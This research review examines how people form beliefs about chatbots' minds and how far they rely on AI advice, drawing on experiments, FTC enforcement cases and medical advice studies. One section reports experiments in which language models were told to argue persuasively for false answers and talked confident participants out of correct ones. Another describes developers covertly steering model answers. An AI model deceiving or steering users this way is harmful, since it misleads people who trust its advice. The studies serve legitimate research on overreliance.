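In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. For each, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious system whose responses GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of Theta's answers were correct and, independently, half of its responses contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant gave the same answer as Theta.

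The companion video again raised attributions of mental capacities by a similar amount. Overall ratings of the cognitive capacities covered in both experiments were 5.22, down from 5.58 nine months earlier. In the tool and companion groups only, people who had used Theta's responses before rating models gave lower cognitive ratings than people who hadn't. The difference across all participants wasn't significant.

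The videos had no significant overall effect on reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 75.8% of the time after no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. Self-contradiction mattered much more. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones.

The machine video made this difference larger. People who watched it agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of inconsistent ones. In the researchers' statistical model, among people who saw no video, the odds of agreeing with Theta were about 2.9 times as high for a consistent response as for an inconsistent one. Among people who saw the machine video, they were about 5.2 times as high. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

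That is plausible, but the participants' answers didn't become more accurate when they relied on Theta less. They got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta had contradicted itself, which is slightly worse than guessing. The design made this likely, because Theta's main answer was correct equally often in consistent and inconsistent responses. Participants who rejected the inconsistent ones therefore rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign that the main answer is wrong.

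The participants also weren't typical of people who use chatbots at work. Well over 90% in both experiments had a bachelor's degree or higher, and the second experiment excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, which might have ruled out the bookkeeper. The researchers measured effects only immediately after participants watched a single video, whereas an advertising campaign repeats its message for months, often to people who are hearing the opposite from somebody else.

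### Attributing intelligence and attributing experience

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured people's existing beliefs and compared them with how often the same people took ChatGPT's advice. The study didn't try to change those beliefs.

In the study, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers. It conflicted with a participant's first answer on about 15 questions, and participants then switched 58% of the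 time. Their final answers were right 63% of the time, almost the same as before.

Either before or after this task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT was conscious, and half of them answered 6 or lower.

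People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. In the main analysis, for each extra 10 points they gave it for intelligence, people switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, but may expect something with emotions to be biased or unpredictable. They add that this could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people may want an adviser with feelings.

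The study found no sign in behaviour that users who think a chatbot is conscious trust it too much, as many people worry they will. Believing that ChatGPT was conscious had a very weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10). The data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not rely on it more. A questionnaire alone would have supported the worry, because it would have measured only reported trust.

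### Why correlation and experiment have to stay apart

Chen and colleagues also checked whether participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, and they did. An extra point on the seven-point scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. Attributions of emotional capacities made no significant difference. This fits the result on intelligence from the country questions, and it is tempting to put the findings together as follows:

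1. The companion video makes people attribute more cognitive capacities to models.
2. People who attribute more cognitive capacities to models rely on them more.
3. So the companion video makes people rely on models more.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise comes from an experiment and the second from a correlation. People who have had many good answers from ChatGPT may rate it as intelligent and also take its advice. If their experience explains both, a video that raises people's ratings without giving them that experience might not make them more likely to take the advice. Someone who is generally enthusiastic about technology might also give high ratings and accept advice readily.

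The second experiment tested the conclusion directly and found no significant difference, but this doesn't rule out an effect of beliefs about cognitive capacities on reliance. If the whole correlation is causal and the companion video raises the cognitive rating by half a point, agreement with Theta should rise from 75.8% to about 77.3%. The estimate for each group was uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, so an effect that small would have been very hard to detect.

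In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who used companion apps such as Replika more often were more inclined to think that ChatGPT was conscious and less inclined to take its advice. The apps may persuade people that chatbots have feelings, but it is just as possible that people who already think so are more attracted to the apps.

Random assignment deals with these difficulties and shows that the machine video caused people to treat inconsistent responses differently, but it does not show which part of the video had this effect. In the first experiment, people who watched that video also felt more positive about models and more confident in using them. The pictures differed too, with the model appearing as a labelled box in two of the videos and as a robot in the companion video.

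### News stories, voices and the word "I"

Less direct messages may have no effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 participants news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation. The wording had no effect on their beliefs about the models' minds. Participants rated ChatGPT as more capable of thinking than infants, animals and robots but less capable than adults, and as less capable of experience than everything else except robots.

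This is consistent with the video experiments. The companion video said directly that models understand people and care about them, whereas a journalist's metaphor only implies it. If that explains the difference, replacing words like "learns" and "knows" in news reports may matter less than critics of such language hope. But the result comes from one study, which Stone presented as a conference poster, and readers may see the same metaphors hundreds of times.

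How a system sounds seems to matter more. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults use a simulated language model. Some participants only read its responses, while others also heard them. The system called itself "I" in some versions and "the system" in others. People who also heard the responses found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one of the contexts the researchers tested.

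Hearing information in a voice doesn't make it more likely to be correct, so any increase in rated accuracy that the voice causes is a mistake. In earlier experiments, people similarly trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice. But Cohn and colleagues report only people's ratings, not their decisions. Colombatto and colleagues cite evidence that making a system more human-like increases the trust people report more than the trust they act on, which matches their own findings on consciousness.

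### What regulators did about false claims

Companies can also break the law by overstating what their AI can do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising, and two of its cases concern such claims.

DoNotPay advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer when it drew up documents and gave advice, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of those features. The final order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

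DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The case therefore didn't establish how often the chatbot's advice was wrong. The central complaint was that the company had compared its product to a professional without checking whether the comparison was true.

Workado made a more precise claim about the program it sold to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It said the program was over 98% accurate on all types of text from systems like ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A customer who expected about 2 mistakes in 100 texts would have got 47. The complaint alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing,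 so it might have done better on student essays than on blog posts.

Under the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. Such orders have the force of law, and each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

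In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the original complaint accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive others, not of exaggerating its product's abilities. When the FTC dropped the order, it said it would keep targeting fraud. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

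A draft policy statement that the FTC published in July 2026 goes further. It addresses AI developers who steer their models' answers towards aims that users don't expect. As Fentonmiller (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, companies market their models as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and undisclosed steering deceives them. Fentonmiller objects that the draft doesn't identify any deceived consumers, and that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as it protects other speech.

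Courts must decide the legal objection, but experiments can test whether marketing creates such expectations. The video studies offer little evidence that it does. The tool video, the closest to ordinary marketing, produced more trust in models' outputs than the companion video, but the researchers don't report a reliable difference between watching it and watching no video.

The DoNotPay and Workado cases concern claims about ability, for which a regulator can ask for test results. It is much less clear what evidence a company could produce to show that its AI companion cares.

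### Whether it helps to tell people that models don't understand

The bookkeeper's friend presumably wants her to be more careful. It is uncertain whether the remark will have that effect, because none of these experiments tested it. The machine video comes closest, but its script didn't include the claim that models lack understanding. It even used the term "context understanding" for one stage of predicting a word.

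People felt more positive about language models after watching the video, and it didn't reliably lower their trust in what the models produce, so there is little sign that it simply put them off. A blunter message might well lower that trust. Saying that a model predicts words is different from saying that its answers are worthless, although some critics and listeners treat the two claims as the same.

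To test whether a message improves judgement, researchers need to examine right and wrong answers separately. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a warning reduces these figures to 70% and 50%, it has only made people more suspicious, since acceptance fell equally for both. If they still accept 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the warning has improved their judgement. The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions, which is useful, but the experiment couldn't show this kind of improvement because the contradictions were unrelated to whether Theta's main answer was correct.

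Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, doubts that explanations can do much to change how people respond to chatbots. Throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living creature with something at stake, so Macrine argues that people respond to a chatbot as if someone were there, even when they accept that it has no inner life. For instance, a person may apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions. Macrine concludes that companies should change how the systems present themselves, because educating users won't be enough.

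This theory fits the effect of a voice on accuracy ratings and the machine video's failure to reduce the mental capacities people attributed to models. The companion video is harder to explain, because it changed people's ratings through a narrated animation about models, not a conversation with one. Macrine could reply that a questionnaire measures what people believe on reflection, while the theory is about how they respond during a conversation. That reply is fair, but it means these experiments haven't really tested the theory.

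Even if the bookkeeper believes her friend's claim that the chatbot "doesn't understand a word", the claim applies equally to everything the chatbot writes, so it gives her no reason to check the advice about the deposit before she checks the formula. She would learn more if the friend pointed out that the chatbot has no information about the refund her colleague has already sent.

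## When people rely on AI too much or too little

The bookkeeper can go wrong with a chatbot's advice in two ways. She may follow it when it recommends the wrong tax treatment for the customer's deposit, or she may ignore a correct recommendation because she has heard that chatbots make things up. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Both measure what people do, regardless of how much they trust the chatbot.

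### What it is worth to tell good advice from bad

Suppose a chatbot user has 100 questions, each with many possible answers. The chatbot gets 80 right. Working alone, she gets 60% right in any set of these questions, including the ones the chatbot gets wrong. When she rejects an answer, she works the question out herself, which may lead her back to the same answer.

| What she does | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right answers |
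|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects all the advice | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Rejects half of it at random | 50% | 50% | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones | 50% | 10% | 72 + 10.8 = 82.8 |

She rejects the same number of wrong answers in the last two rows, so the difference in her score comes entirely from how many right answers she keeps. If she can't tell good advice from bad, becoming more or less trusting only moves her score between 60 and 80.

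If she rejects w wrong answers and r right ones, she corrects 60% of those wrong answers and replaces 40% of those right answers with wrong ones, so her score changes by 0.6w − 0.4r. In the last row, that is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. The chatbot gives four right answers for every wrong one, so she beats it only if she is more than about 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

Measuring reliance in real people is harder, because someone who gives the same answer as a chatbot may have had that answer already. Many experimenters therefore record people's answers before and after the advice, as in the study with country populations, and look mainly at cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

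### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research on advice from computers found that people sometimes relied on it too little and sometimes too much. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a person, a pattern called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. In much of this work the advice was a number or a simple choice, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its answer and respond to objections.

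### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. For example, they had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it will be on day 10. (The answer is day 9.) The students in the first two experiments got about 49% right, no better than guessing.

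Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which was told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants.

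| Experiment | Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | After a helpful record | After a mixed record | After an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly about half the time. In Experiment 3, a harder test, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly and with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant was always wrong.

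Without feedback, participants didn't treat the assistants differently. The gap between 48% and 38% isn't statistically significant, so an always-wrong record probably didn't make an assistant more persuasive, but four false answers in a row didn't measurably reduce its influence either. With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one.

That is usually good news about feedback, but the 67% were also relying too much on the helpful assistant. They had come to trust it, and it persuaded them to give up a right answer they had been almost sure of. Without feedback, it persuaded only 38%. Feedback taught participants how far to trust each assistant, but not how to tell a false answer from a good one.

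Participants did detect some falsehoods. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, even without feedback, they sided with the assistant in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted a false answer didn't go on to doubt the assistant that gave it. In Experiment 1, participants who had received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still sided with it in 61% of the final disagreements.

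When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones among people who were 90% confident, and almost none among people who were 50% confident. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who said they had more expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoy thinking hard were.

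The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 people online. Some served as advisers, and the rest took advice and received feedback. Over all five questions, those taking advice ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including questions on which they agreed with the adviser from the start. When they disagreed with the adviser on the first question, before either kind of adviser had a record, they adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

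This resembles algorithm appreciation, but the advisers' messages also differed greatly. The model's were about four times as long. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and a physics teacher might have done much better. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly.

These experiments don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because chatbots aren't normally instructed to defend false answers. The students all came from one American university, had only five short conversations each, and earned nothing extra for being accurate. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to discover that it is unreliable, provided they find out when it was wrong.

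People's reports suggest that finding errors in an AI's answers often does little to change their trust in it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about answers that ChatGPT had made up. About half (49%) said these hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people had expected errors all along. One respondent said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% or 80% when the answer mattered.

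### Confidence that doesn't reach the reader

A model that chooses between answers A, B, C and D assigns each a probability. The probability of the chosen answer is often a fair guide to whether it is right, but users normally see an explanation instead, which may sound equally sure whether that probability is high or low.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information gets lost. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, models released between 2022 and 2024, and asked them to judge how likely each answer was to be right, using only the model's explanation and what they already knew.

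One can test such judgements by picking a right answer and a wrong answer at random and checking whether the right one received more confidence. It did 75% to 78% of the time when the confidence came from the models' own probabilities, and about 59% to 60% of the time when it came from people reading the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would give 50%.

People also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, which is a separate failing called miscalibration. To measure it, researchers group answers by how confident people were in them, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the bookkeeper is 90% sure of 60 answers, 36 of which are right, and 50% sure of another 40, 20 of which are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18.

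A person can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell good advice from bad. If a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and a user is 80% confident in every answer, her calibration error is zero, but she doesn't know which 20 answers to reject.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues gave people answers with long explanations, short explanations or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. Longer explanations made people more confident, but people who read them were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that training on people's ratings may contribute to the problem, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

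### From one good answer to the next task

The bookkeeper also has to decide which questions to ask a chatbot. She may reason, as she would about a colleague, that if it writes good formulas, it can probably handle tax.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. When people did generalise, they did so fairly predictably, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their estimates than a right one.

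People guessed wrong when the model made mistakes that a teacher wouldn't expect from a student. Llama 2, a model from 2023, solved a problem about household saving but got a plain arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of which positions three football players had swapped, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

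A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. When she sees the second model do multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. It gets a third of them wrong.

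They looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who required 99% confidence. The differences at 99% were tiny, however (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1). People's expectations were also predicted by a program trained on the survey, and nobody delegated any work. The examples are better evidence than the ranking, and newer models may fail in different places.

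### Members of the public with medical questions

In the largest of these studies, people often received good advice and didn't use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run from August to October 2024, in which 1,298 British adults were given descriptions of someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

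Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the right action, and worse at naming conditions.

Some of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models' answers also varied erratically with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

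The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but in about half of those or more, the user's final answer left it out. This underreliance is understandable, because a model typically suggested about two conditions and only 34% of all suggestions were right. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, which suggests that they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

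The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more carefully or panic. The models are also old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests. But they doubt that test scores predict how well people will do with a model, because the scores in their own study didn't. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on exam questions while its users got fewer than 20% of the answers right. Simulated patients played by another language model weren't much better predictors, since they did better than the real people and failed on different cases.

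### Doctors who reject correct advice

Doctors know what to tell a chatbot, but they don't always use its good advice either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the choice of an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They could then change their answer.

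The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been wrong and the assistant was right, they switched to its answer only 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. The rates of underreliance and overreliance were therefore almost equal, at about 36% and 35%.

Relying too little on the assistant did much more damage than relying too much, because the assistant was usually right. Doctors rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times. The published counts imply that the assistant was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher if they had always accepted its answer. No group thought about the questions twice without the assistant, so some of the doctors' improvement may have come simply from doing that.

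### Remedies and their costs

Timely feedback has the largest measured effect on how people treat a bad assistant. In Experiment 3 it reduced the always-wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21%. But someone has to know the right answer and supply it quickly. The bookkeeper can check a formula within seconds by adding up the column. If she treated the deposit wrongly, she may not find out until a tax inspector writes to her, if ever. A good record can also make people less careful, as the helpful assistant's 67% shows.

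Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which a model's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched its internal confidence. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't become more accurate, because most of them knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

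So "I am not sure" helps most when the user has somewhere else to go. The bookkeeper can't improve an answer about ibuprofen by guessing, but she can call a pharmacist. The method also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and it isn't always.

Citing sources gives people something to check, but it can also reassure them when it shouldn't. The doctors in the dermatology study judged whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer:

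| | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, assistant right: switched to the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and doctors who already found an answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it. Everyone in the study had sources, so it can't show how much difference the sources themselves made. In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanations. When they reached the wrong verdict,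 their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading sources also takes time, and people use chatbots partly to save time.

Making users answer first should help them notice when the AI disagrees with them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that measures which force people to think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance. But participants in both the dermatology study and the experiments with always-wrong assistants answered first, and many still gave up right answers. Neither study included a group that saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell how much answering first helped. Liu, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) that such measures can also cause underreliance and add mental effort. The chatbot would also save the bookkeeper no work if she wrote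 every formula herself before asking for one.

Liu and colleagues would prefer software that intervenes only when someone seems to need it. They planted false information in GPT-4's answers and watched 77 people use it for three tasks. People who accepted less of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who accepted more tended to copy whole sections. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked the model about it, then accepted it anyway, so asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking. A program might detect these habits and prompt the user to check, but the study didn't test whether that would work.

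### When the model is usually better than its user

Suppose a new chatbot gets 95 of the bookkeeper's 100 questions right. She is as good as before at spotting errors, so she still rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. On average, she rejects 2.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones, which changes her score by 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 9.5 = −2.3. Her score falls from 95 to 92.7, whereas rejecting the old chatbot's answers at the same rates raised it from 80 to 82.8. To beat the new chatbot, she would have to be nearly 13 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

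An expert who got 90% right on her own would instead gain 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 9.5 = 1.3 points from the same pattern of rejection. This may help explain why supervision worked in the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system, contained clinically significant made-up content. They usually caught it, and cardiologists working with the system made fewer errors overall. When they questioned AMIE about something it had made up, it corrected itself, unlike the assistants instructed to defend a false answer.

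The arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others. If one wrong answer in 100 could damage somebody's kidneys, catching it may be worth getting several trivial questions wrong. The arithmetic also assumes that the user's only alternative is her own answer. She may have a test that a right answer nearly always passes, such as adding up the column by hand. Checking then takes a little time but rarely makes her reject a right answer.

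Better models also make fewer mistakes for people to learn from. If a chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers, somebody who asks it 30 questions has about a 74% chance of seeing no errors (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). She may reasonably conclude that it is reliable, and be less likely to check a later answer that is wrong. Telling her to be more suspicious of every answer would mostly make her reject good advice.

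For the deposit, a strong model may well be more accurate about the tax rules than the bookkeeper, and she would usually be wrong to replace its reading with her own guess. But only she can tell it about the refund, and like many participants in the Oxford experiment, she may not realise she needs to.
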